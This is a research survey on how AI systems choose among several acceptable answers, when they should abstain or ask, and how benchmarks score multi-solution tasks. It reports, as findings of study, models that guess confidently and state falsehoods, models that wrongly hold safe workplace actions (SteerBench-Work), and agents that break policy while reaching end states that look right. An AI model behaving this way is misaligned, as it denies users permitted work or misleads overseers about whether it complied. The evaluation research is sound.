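### Picking an acceptable answer from several candidates

A system that generates several candidates and returns only one must choose which to return. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that it can do so without ranking the acceptable candidates. Their method needs training data in which every sampled response is marked accepted or rejected, much like the data that response-set elicitation collects. The method draws a random pair of responses for each prompt, discards the pair if both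 have the same mark, and otherwise uses it to train a comparator, a model that picks the better of two responses.

For a new prompt, the system samples several candidates, and the comparator judges every pair. The winner of each pair gets a point, and the system returns a candidate with the most points.

This works as long as at least one candidate is acceptable and the comparator is right about every pair that contains exactly one acceptable candidate. Suppose *B* candidates are unacceptable. Each acceptable candidate beats all of them, so it gets at least *B* points. Each unacceptable candidate can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it gets at most *B* − 1 points. The highest scorer must then be acceptable.

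The comparator's other results don't matter and needn't be consistent. It might rate the morning flight above the evening flight, the evening flight above asking, and asking above the morning flight. No ranking fits all three results. But each of these actions beats one of the other two, as well as the refund and doing nothing, so each gets three points. The refund and doing nothing get at most one point each, and the assistant picks one of the three acceptable actions at random.

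Comparisons can also succeed where a pass/fail model fails. Suppose an airline allows compensation up to a limit that varies unpredictably from case to case. A model can't learn whether $150 is allowed in a new case, so its pass/fail verdict is a guess. But if the candidates are $100 and $150 and at least one is allowed, $100 must be allowed. The comparator only has to learn that when exactly one amount is allowed, it's the smaller one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu use a more abstract version of this example to show that it can fail to learn a pass/fail reward first and then pick a response that passes. Their argument doesn't rule out a reward model with graded scores, which could score smaller amounts higher.

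The guarantee requires a very accurate comparator. Suppose the model gives an acceptable response at least 30% of the time and the system should succeed on 95% of prompts. The formula then gives 13 candidates, which means 78 comparisons. For a random pair of responses, the chance that exactly one is acceptable and the comparator picks the other must be no more than about 1 in 3,100. This limit is cautious because it assumes that any such mistake could spoil the result. If every candidate is unacceptable, the tournament still returns one, and the scores don't show that it is unacceptable.

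### When is a second answer worth collecting?

The tournament needs several marked responses to each training prompt. Fine-tuning can also use several, and developers can often generate them cheaply with an existing model. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) worked out when generating more responses per prompt is a better use of money than collecting new prompts. They wanted a model that reproduces the whole spread of valid responses, which is a more demanding goal than giving one acceptable answer.

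A training set is a sample, so the average loss on it is only an estimate of the true average. With *N* prompts and *K* responses to each, the variance of that estimate is

*V*ₚ/*N* + *V*ᵣ/(*NK*)

*V*ₚ measures how much the average loss differs from prompt to prompt, and *V*ᵣ measures how much it differs between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the second term. If the two variances are equal, a second response per prompt cuts the total by 25%, but even unlimited responses can't cut it by more than half. For a fixed budget, the best number of responses per prompt is

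*K* = √((*V*ᵣ/*V*ₚ) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response))

To test this, Amin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets, with one or two randomly chosen responses per prompt. They measured its loss on reference responses that it hadn't seen. The suggested number of responses assumes that a prompt costs ten times as much as a response.

| Dataset | *V*ᵣ/*V*ₚ | Suggested responses per prompt | Loss with one | Loss with two | Reduction |
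|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

Programming had the highest ratio and gained the most, as predicted, but there were only four datasets, and the two with the lowest ratios came out in the wrong order. Lower loss means the model assigns more probability to the reference responses, which isn't the same as giving better answers. On the programming problems, though, the model trained on two responses was also the most likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts. In a separate test on the Gold dataset, the loss of seven models kept falling as the number of responses rose from 1 to 16, but the models' own answers stopped covering the reference responses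 any better at around 8 to 16.

Extra responses help little when prompts vary much more than the responses to them, or when new prompts are cheap. They also help less if the dataset already contains the same question in different words with different answers. Amin and colleagues tested this with a set of questions that each had four wordings and four valid responses:

| Training data for each question | Loss |
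|---|---|
| One wording, one response | 1.691 |
| One wording, four responses | 1.622 |
| Four wordings, each with a different response | 1.616 |
| Four wordings, each with a similar response | 1.630 |
| Four wordings, each with all four responses | 1.566 |

Training on four wordings of a prompt, each with a different response, worked as well as training on four responses to one wording. Similar responses helped slightly less but still gave most of the improvement over a single example, so much of that improvement may come from having four times as many examples rather than from seeing different answers.

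A dataset can have several responses per prompt and still teach a model to give only one kind of answer, depending on how the developer selects the responses. When Amin and colleagues kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest, the fine-tuned model earned the highest reward but had the least varied answers and the worst fit to the reference responses. They prove that if one kind of answer dominates the very top scores, selecting from a larger pool reduces variety further, because eventually every response kept is of that kind. Choosing at random from the pool avoids this, provided that the pool contains varied and acceptable responses.

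### Training on one standard answer

Some developers deliberately train a model on one answer per problem, even when other answers would be acceptable. Reasoning Core, a collection of problem generators built by Sileo and colleagues, gives most problems one canonical answer for training but accepts any valid answer when it scores the model. If the answer is a set, for example, the training target can list its members in alphabetical order, while the scorer ignores the order. For planning problems, the scorer carries out the proposed plan and checks whether it works.

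Sileo and colleagues put the items in a fixed order so that the model doesn't have to make arbitrary early choices. Suppose the answer is the set of blue, green and red. There are six ways to order it, and if the training data use all six equally, even a perfect model can't get its average loss per answer below ln 6, or about 1.79. It has to divide its probability for the first word among three colours, and the options for the second word depend on the first. With alphabetical order, the whole answer is predictable, so the loss can fall to zero. For a set of ten items, random ordering alone would add about 15 to the loss.

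A fixed convention also makes the demonstrator simple, and maximum likelihood works well when the demonstrator is simple. The model can learn both how the answers are written and what makes them correct. Nothing is lost when the alternatives differ only in the order of a list or the names of variables.

There is little evidence for canonical answers in particular. Adding Reasoning Core's data to the training of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 33.1 to 41.7, and improved three other reasoning scores by between 0.6 and 1.7 points, but these gains come from the whole collection, including its choice of problems. Sileo and colleagues also found that short answers worked better as training targets than accurate step-by-step records of the algorithm that solves the problem. They were comparing how much of the working to include, and didn't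 test one standard answer against several varied ones.

The results on multiple responses suggest that training on a single canonical answer would hurt a model when the acceptable answers differ in more than form. For example, a model that has learned to solve the same programming problem with two different algorithms can try the second when the first fails. A developer can combine the two practices by keeping one response for each distinct approach and writing them all in the same format.

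## When should a system offer several actions, ask a question or decline?

A model that has learned several acceptable answers still has to decide how many to give, and that depends on why there are several. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. A doctor might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone, and might order a blood count and a urine test. Both tests are appropriate, but the patient probably has only one of the two conditions, and treating the wrong one could do harm. Anyone who gets several answers from a model needs to know whether they are all acceptable, like the tests, or are guesses of which probably only one is right, like the diagnoses.

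### Keeping every action within a margin of the best

Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy that picks the highest-valued action in each situation. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, instead trained set-valued policies, which return every action whose value is close enough to the best. They had in mind medicine, where researchers often reward a treatment policy for keeping patients alive because survival is easy to measure. Two doses with the same effect on survival may have different side effects. If the system offers both, the doctor and patient can weigh what the reward leaves out.

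The margin is a percentage of the best value. Suppose three treatments have values of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70, and the margin is 5%. The cut-off is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the system offers the first two. For a sicker patient whose best treatment has a value of 0.20, the cut-off would be 0.19. A fixed margin of 0.04 would give the first patient the same two options, but it would let the system offer the second patient a treatment with a value of 0.16, a fifth below the best.

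Treatment is a series of decisions, so small losses build up. If each of ten decisions may give up 5% of the value still available, the patient could end up with only 60% of the original value (0.95¹⁰). Tang and colleagues therefore value each action by assuming that every later decision will be the worst one the policy allows. In the example, the 0.78 treatment stays in the set only if the worst later choices would lower its value by no more than 0.02. The researchers prove that this rule defines exactly one policy if rewards are never negative and the patient can't return to an earlier state. Without those conditions there may be no such policy, and in simulations training sometimes failed to converge when the margin was large.

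The researchers tested the method on the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. With a 5% margin, it offered more than one combination in half of the health states. On a scale where survival counts as 100 and death as −100, the doctors' actual decisions averaged 73.1. The single best policy scored an estimated 91.6 by one statistical method and 92.2 by another, while the set-valued policy scored 84.3 and 89.7. Offering a choice therefore lowered the estimated score by about 8% with the first method and 3% with the second.

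Nobody treated patients with these policies, and estimating from old records what a different treatment would have done is notoriously difficult. Tang and colleagues put more weight on whether the sets made clinical sense. Most did, since they grouped similar doses, but the policy also treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. The researchers suggest that the patients in these cases were so ill that treatment made little difference. Another possible explanation is that the records contain too few similar untreated patients to show a difference.

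### Sets that reflect missing evidence

A later paper, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), builds a range of acceptable doses directly from this kind of uncertainty, rejecting only those significantly worse than the recommended dose. Even this lenient rule rejected 69.9% of doctors' decisions.

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for any number of treatments. It calculates a range of plausible values for each treatment, then keeps every treatment whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end. The table applies this to the three treatments from before, with invented ranges that narrow as data accumulate.

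| Data | Value 0.80 | Value 0.78 | Value 0.70 | Highest lower end | Treatments offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 0.74–0.86 | 0.72–0.84 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.74 | All three |
| More | 0.78–0.82 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.78 | First two |
| Plenty | 0.795–0.805 | 0.775–0.785 | 0.695–0.705 | 0.795 | First only |

With enough data, this method offers only the best treatment, even if the runner-up is almost as good, whereas the 5% margin would keep both. So the margin suits a developer who wants to offer every acceptable action, and the ranges suit one who wants to show when the data can't settle which treatment is best. A system could also combine the two by dropping a treatment only when the data show that it is more than 5% worse than the best.

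Sets also improve on an older arrangement in which the system either recommends one treatment or hands the whole decision to a person. With three or more treatments, a set can rule out the bad ones and leave the rest to the doctor. The set's value then depends on how the doctor chooses from it. Picking at random from the first two treatments gives an average value of 0.79, and adding the third lowers it to 0.76. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues use random choice as a cautious estimate, assuming that doctors do better than chance. They calculate a second estimate from how often doctors chose each treatment in the past.

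Conformal prediction is a common way to build a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum chance of including the correct one. A developer takes 99 questions with known answers and finds the highest score that at least 90 of the correct answers reach. For a new question, the system returns every candidate that scores at least that high. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct answer.

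That figure is an average over questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and their sets always contain the answer, the sets for the hard questions can miss it half the time and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking different kinds of questions. With language models, nobody can list every possible answer to score, so in practice the system scores a sample of the model's own answers. A correct answer missing from that sample can't be in the set.

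A set can also meet the guarantee while containing bad answers. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues point out that their sets can meet it by including an optimal treatment alongside much worse ones. Like the list of two diagnoses, a conformal set narrows down the possibilities, but nobody should pick from it at random.

### Training a model to list several answers

Puri and colleagues propose Multi-Answer RL, which trains a language model to reason once and then give several different answers. The reward is the number of those answers that appear in a reference set of correct ones. If there is only one correct answer, the model earns the reward when any of its answers is right.

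In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer. The reward then falls by the average squared gap between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30, and the reference set contains the first two. The reward is

2 − (0.6² + 0.7² + 0.3²)/3 ≈ 1.69

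The average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is smallest when each stated confidence equals the real chance of being right, so exaggerated confidence increases the average.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give three answers on each of three tasks: medical diagnosis from a short description that could fit several conditions, question answering with some of the necessary paragraphs removed, and writing short programs. They compared the results with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. The table covers the version without confidences.

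| Task | Training | Correct answers per set of three | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Missing paragraphs | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Missing paragraphs | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Programming | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

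Multi-Answer RL found more correct answers on every task and used at most about half as much text, because the model didn't have to repeat its reasoning for each answer. When the researchers drew 30 diagnoses from each model, the model trained on sets gave about eight different diagnoses and the other gave about four.

The model trained to give several diagnoses produced a better list, but its first diagnosis was right less often. The single-answer model's accuracy fell by the same amount, to 42%, when the researchers asked it for three diagnoses at once, so the cause may be the request for a list rather than the training. A doctor who reads all three diagnoses may well accept this loss in return for a better list, but software that acts on the first answer would lose accuracy without benefiting from the list.

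The basic reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the model always gives three, and only about a quarter of the diagnoses it listed were in the reference set. Stated confidences can help the reader discount the weak ones. On the diagnosis task, the model's confidence in its first answer differed from its accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average when training rewarded accurate confidences, and by 16 points when it didn't. This training worked less well on the questions with missing paragraphs. There, the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, which left no room for all three answers to be wrong, even though the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time.

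### When does a guess pay?

If every answer a model can think of is probably wrong, it may do better to abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the decision to a person. Whether abstaining pays depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

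The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p*, the model's probability of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, the developer sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer must lose 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

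| Confidence needed | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score when 70% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where even a wild guess beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

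Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 40 right. Right-or-wrong grading gives the guesser 640 points and the abstaining model 600, so developers who choose between models or training methods by accuracy will tend to choose guessers. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the guesser's 360 errors bring its score down to −440, while the abstaining model still has 600.

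Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question. If the penalty is not stated, a model does well only when the penalty happens to suit its level of caution. Stating it lets a model adjust how readily it answers, so the same model can be best at every penalty level.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on 4,326 short factual questions, using four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard reduced errors compared with the models' ordinary answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties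 of 1, 3 and 9, it improved all four models' scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

This shows that the scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard looks worth using. The researchers didn't train any models under the different rules, so we can't conclude from their results how many of today's false answers come from right-or-wrong grading.

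The rule can also fail when a benchmark accepts only one answer. If a question has five equally good answers and the key lists one, a model that knows all five has only a 20% chance of matching the key. With a penalty of 3 it should therefore abstain, even though any of the five would be right. The decision should depend on the model's chance of giving an acceptable answer, and the penalty works properly only if the grader accepts every acceptable answer.

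### Giving a less precise answer

A model that can't reliably give an exact answer can often give a less precise one. For example, it might give a different day each time it is asked when Albert Einstein was born, but always the year 1879. Guessing the exact date risks an error, but if the model declines to answer, the user doesn't get the year either. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to give the most precise answer they could support.

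They asked each model the same question 20 times and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 responses agreed on. They then trained the model to give that value, or to say "I don't know" if there wasn't one. To score answers, they gave a wrong answer −1, an abstention 0, and a correct answer between 0 and 1 according to how far it narrowed down the possibilities. For dates, they started from a period of 1,000 years. A correct day earns 1 and a correct year earns

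ln(1000/1) / ln(1000 × 365) ≈ 0.54

A correct century earns 0.18. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the day, 95% sure of the year and 99% sure of the century. Its options are then worth:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Points if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Year | 95% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Century | 99% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

Giving the year is the best choice here, although giving the day is also better than abstaining. A model that could only give a full answer or none would have guessed the day.

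The training raised all four models' scores on birth and death dates. For comparison, the researchers also scored a much simpler method, which shortens every answer to the same level of detail, such as the year. They used the level that scored best on the test itself, which gave the simple method an advantage.

| Model | Before training | Best single level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
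| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Training clearly beat the single level for two of the models and made no real difference for the smallest. Gemma, the largest, would have done better by always giving the year. Its score on places also fell slightly after training, while the other three models' scores rose.

On other kinds of question, Gemma gave more correct answers after training, but its old responses beat the new ones more often than they lost when the researchers ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the old response won, the trained model had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring only 80% agreement encouraged it to answer when it should have abstained. A model can also repeat the same mistake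 20 times, so agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

### Noticing that the answer isn't settled

In Einstein's case, the fact exists, but the model may not know it. A passenger's wishes, by contrast, can be unsettled. Suppose a passenger has said only that they prefer early flights to late ones and direct flights to connections. That doesn't determine whether they would prefer an early flight with a connection to a late direct flight. To handle this well, an assistant has to notice that its instructions don't contain the answer.

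Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B. They gave the models people's rankings and asked questions about them, some of which the rankings didn't settle. The models did much worse on the unsettled questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings.

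For example, someone who ranks four items might prefer the first and fourth together to the second and third, or the other way round. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when the choice was between that item alone and 20 others. They rarely mentioned that they were assuming this preference. Counting answers as correct when the model mentioned its assumption barely changed the results.

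Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a multiple-choice option helped models recognise questions that the rankings didn't settle. But on some questions it led Claude to pick that option when the rankings did settle the answer. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B sometimes made the same mistake without the option, calling two items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences linked them.

Models also guess when a question is plainly incomplete. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the thing each factual question was about, like asking "How tall is it?" without saying what "it" is. Five open-weight models asked for clarification about a third of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Their guesses were less accurate than their answers to complete questions, and users could not tell this from the wording.

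### Asking before acting

Asking can be much better than abstaining, because the user may supply what is missing. Suppose a correct booking is worth 1 point to the airline, a wrong one costs 3, and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant should then book rather than do nothing if it is more than 75% sure. Now suppose it can ask, and that the delay costs 0.1 points but leads to the right booking. Asking is worth 0.9, so booking straight away is better only if

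*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0.9

This requires *p* to be above 0.975. An assistant that is 90% sure should therefore ask, even though it would be right to act if it couldn't reach the passenger.

A benchmark can reward a model for asking good questions only if it gives the user a way to answer. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests how well models use software tools, has a multi-turn part with 800 items in four categories. In two of these, one turn lacks something the model needs, such as the name of the stock it should buy or the function for buying it. According to the benchmark's documentation, the model should ask for it. But *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scorer skips that turn.

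The simulated user follows a fixed script, so it supplies the missing detail on the next turn whether or not the model asked for it, and it never replies to anything else. A model that asks for the stock's name gets no credit for asking. If it then asks for confirmation before placing the order, it fails the whole item because it made no tool call on a turn that requires one. A model that guesses the stock isn't penalized on that turn, although a wrong order may cause it to fail later.

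The benchmark also contains a complete version of each incomplete item, which Liu and Han used to build 223 pairs of the same request with and without the necessary information. They counted only actions that would change something, such as placing an order, so looking up a price didn't count. A model's decision score is the average of how often it acts on the complete version and how often it holds back on the incomplete one. A model that always acts or always holds back scores 50%.

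| Model | Official score on the incomplete items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1% | 89.7% | 66.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
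| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 rises from sixth place to first, and the official leader, Qwen3.6 27B, drops to fifth. The new order at the top is uncertain. The top six models are within 5 points of each other, and GPT-5.4 came first in only 78% of repeated resamples of the items. But the same six models are 26 points apart on the official score, so that score must mostly reflect something other than the decision to ask.

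An experiment with prompts supports this. Liu and Han instructed GPT-5.4 to act and not ask questions. It then acted more often on both versions of the items, so its decision score barely changed (up 1.1 points, within the margin of error). Its official score, however, rose by 13.5 and 16 points in the two categories with missing information. They gave Gemma 4 31B the opposite instruction, to ask before guessing. Its decision score rose by 4.5 points, but its official score rose by only half a point in one of those categories and fell by 5 points in the other.

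Much of GPT-5.4's gain in official score came from persistence rather than from guessing the missing detail. In about 55% of the items it newly passed, the model had originally asked its question and received the information, but then stopped calling tools on a later turn. With the instruction, it kept calling them. A developer who tuned a model to this benchmark would still learn to discourage questions.

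The decision score counts both errors equally. Acting on a guess is far worse than asking an unnecessary question when the action is a stock order that nobody can reverse, but the question may be worse when the action is a lookup. The score also doesn't assess what the model wrote when it held back, although a separate check by a language model found that 86.5% of those replies asked for the missing information or reported the missing function.

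### Can a system hold back too often?

An assistant that asks about everything or refuses everything is useless. Developers may well produce one if they reward caution without also penalising unnecessary questions and refusals. For example, a benchmark that penalises only reckless actions would give a perfect score to a model that never acted.

In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) count it as an error to hold an action that should proceed or to allow one that should be held. Each of their 106 scenarios gives a model a proposed action at work, such as sending a payment or changing a live system, and the available evidence. The model must either let the action proceed or hold it for review. Proceeding is correct in 56 scenarios and holding is correct in 50, so a system that always holds scores only 47.2%.

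Across 30 combinations of model and settings, models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those that should have stopped. Many of the wrong holds came in scenarios that resemble a well-known scandal but contain evidence that the action is safe. In one scenario, an agent proposes to send debt notices to 12,400 welfare recipients, using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations held the action. In the reversed version, the agent proposes a single notice, and signed checks confirm that it is lawful, the records support it and the recipient has had due process. Only 6 of the 30 let it proceed. Overall, models were right on 98.5% of the scenarios based on real incidents and 63.8% of the reversed versions, which suggests that they often reacted to the familiar danger and gave too little weight to evidence that it was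 absent.

The rates depend on who decides what is safe. The figures use the benchmark owners' labels, which matched the majority of three other raters in 87.7% of scenarios. Under the other raters' labels, models wrongly held 41.1% of actions and wrongly allowed 0.36%, so the imbalance was even larger.

Differences in how the requests look may explain why these results differ from those on BFCL, where models acted on 22% to 48% of the incomplete requests. A BFCL request looks harmless but lacks a detail, while a SteerBench-Work action looks dangerous even though it comes with all the evidence needed to approve it. Models may therefore be too bold when a request looks harmless and too cautious when an action looks dangerous. A general instruction to be more careful would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

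A 28% rate of wrong holds isn't necessarily too high either. If an unnecessary review takes a minute and a wrong payment can't be recovered, a system should proceed only when its confidence is very high, so it will sometimes hold actions that turn out to be fine. That justifies caution when the evidence is unclear, but it is a weaker reason for holding the single debt notice, because the signed checks already provided the answers to the questions a reviewer would ask.

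## How should a benchmark score a task with several valid solutions?

When a task has several valid solutions, a benchmark can reject valid work (a false rejection) or accept invalid work (a false acceptance). Four common scoring designs go wrong in different places:

| Design | Valid work it tends to reject | Invalid work it tends to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Match to one reference | Anything that differs from the reference | Work that resembles the reference but fails where it matters |
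| Check of the end state, or tests | Results that the checks didn't anticipate | Harm or rule-breaking that the checks don't cover |
| Lists of interchangeable actions | Equivalent actions missing from the list | The right actions followed by a wrong conclusion |
| Several rated references | Good solutions far from every reference | Bad solutions close to a good reference |

Adding checks rarely fixes both problems, because each new check that catches bad work also gives valid work another way to fail.

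### Matching one reference

A popular score for self-driving software is the average distance, in metres, between the path it proposes and the path the car took. Suppose a box lies in the road and the driver passed it two metres to the left. Passing two metres to the right is just as safe, but at the box that path is four metres from the recorded one. Driving straight into the box is only two metres off, so it gets the better score. In *MTR-VP*, Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) avoid calling the recorded path "ground truth" because other paths may also have been acceptable.

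A reference answer can also go out of date. An agent that correctly reports today's share price would be marked wrong if it were scored against last month's. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) re-ran recorded requests to online tools such as databases and market-data services. Of the 938 requests that went through, only 33% returned the same result as before.

### Checking the result

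Checking the end state avoids this dependence on one route. In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), agents carry out office work across simulated business applications, and a program then inspects the data in those applications. An agent that updates a sales record five times scores the same as one that updates it once. The program also checks for things that should not have happened, because otherwise an agent could pass by emailing everyone in the company, including the intended recipient.

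Shepard and Salimans keep the checks exact by allowing little variation in the result. In one task, the agent follows a written policy to decide which of two clashing meetings gives way, then adds "RESCHEDULED" to the start of that meeting's title. A sensible person might have moved the meeting or written to its organiser, but the instructions rule that out. This is a fair way to get a reliable score, though it removes much of the choice the same job would involve in an office.

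*τ²-Bench* leaves more room for judgement, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measures how well different scorers handle it. Im ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as agents on 90 of the benchmark's airline and shop tasks, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's own scorer compares the final database and a list of required actions with an answer key. Im compared that scorer with language models that read the transcript, and with a simple check of whether the database changed if and only if the task called for a change.

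Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any scorer's verdict. The table shows how often each scorer was wrong about whether the agent had handled the customer's request correctly. The rates follow from Im's estimates for the full set of conversations.

| Scorer | Correct conversations rejected | Incorrect conversations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| End state and required actions | 20% | 16% |
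| GPT-4.1-mini, reading the transcript | 2% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the transcript | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the transcript and the company's rules | 74% | 0% |
| Whether the database changed as expected | 3% | 50% |

The end-state scorer matched human judgments most often, but it rejected about one in five correct conversations. Im doesn't break these rejections down by cause. Some may come from the ambiguous airline policies that Cao found, where the answer key accepts only one of several defensible actions.

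Consistent verdicts from a model judge can be misleading. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98% of conversations but agreed with the end-state scorer on only 56%. The labelled sample included 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The end-state scorer and the simple check caught all 11. With the full transcript, GPT-4.1-mini passed 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. When given the company's rules, Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged correct in every respect.

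These rates are rough. The sample is small, the only labellers were Im and a colleague, and they initially disagreed on about 16% of the conversations. Both agents are also well behind current models. But the direction of the errors is clear, and a developer who relied on GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts would have badly overestimated both agents.

An agent can also break the rules and still reach an end state that looks right. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found that on the same airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data violated policy even though the final database matched the key. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without checking whether it qualifies, and the booking might happen to qualify. To catch this, a benchmark has to check the steps as well as the result.

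### When tests reject correct code

Software tests are the best-known way to accept many solutions without listing them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In principle, any change that solves the problem passes.

OpenAI audited the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description were flawed enough to fail correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one set of tests imports a new function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that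 names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and bad tests are one reason for such failures. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. These flaws matter most for the best models. A model that solves 30% of the problems still has plenty of fair ones left to solve, while a model near 80% may be failing mainly because its correct code doesn't resemble the original fix. At that point, a higher score can even be a sign that the model saw the fixes during training, since that would help it guess function names the problems don't state.

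Tests also let bad code through. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench and found 345 faulty changes that the original tests had passed. Correcting these affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Given both audits, tests need to cover more of the behaviour that the description asks for and less of how one developer implemented it. One safeguard is to have several programmers solve each problem independently, then examine every test that fails any of their working solutions.

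### Listing interchangeable actions

Some tasks, such as looking up share prices, leave no changed end state to inspect, so a scorer has to look at what the agent did. Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark for such tasks from 121 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

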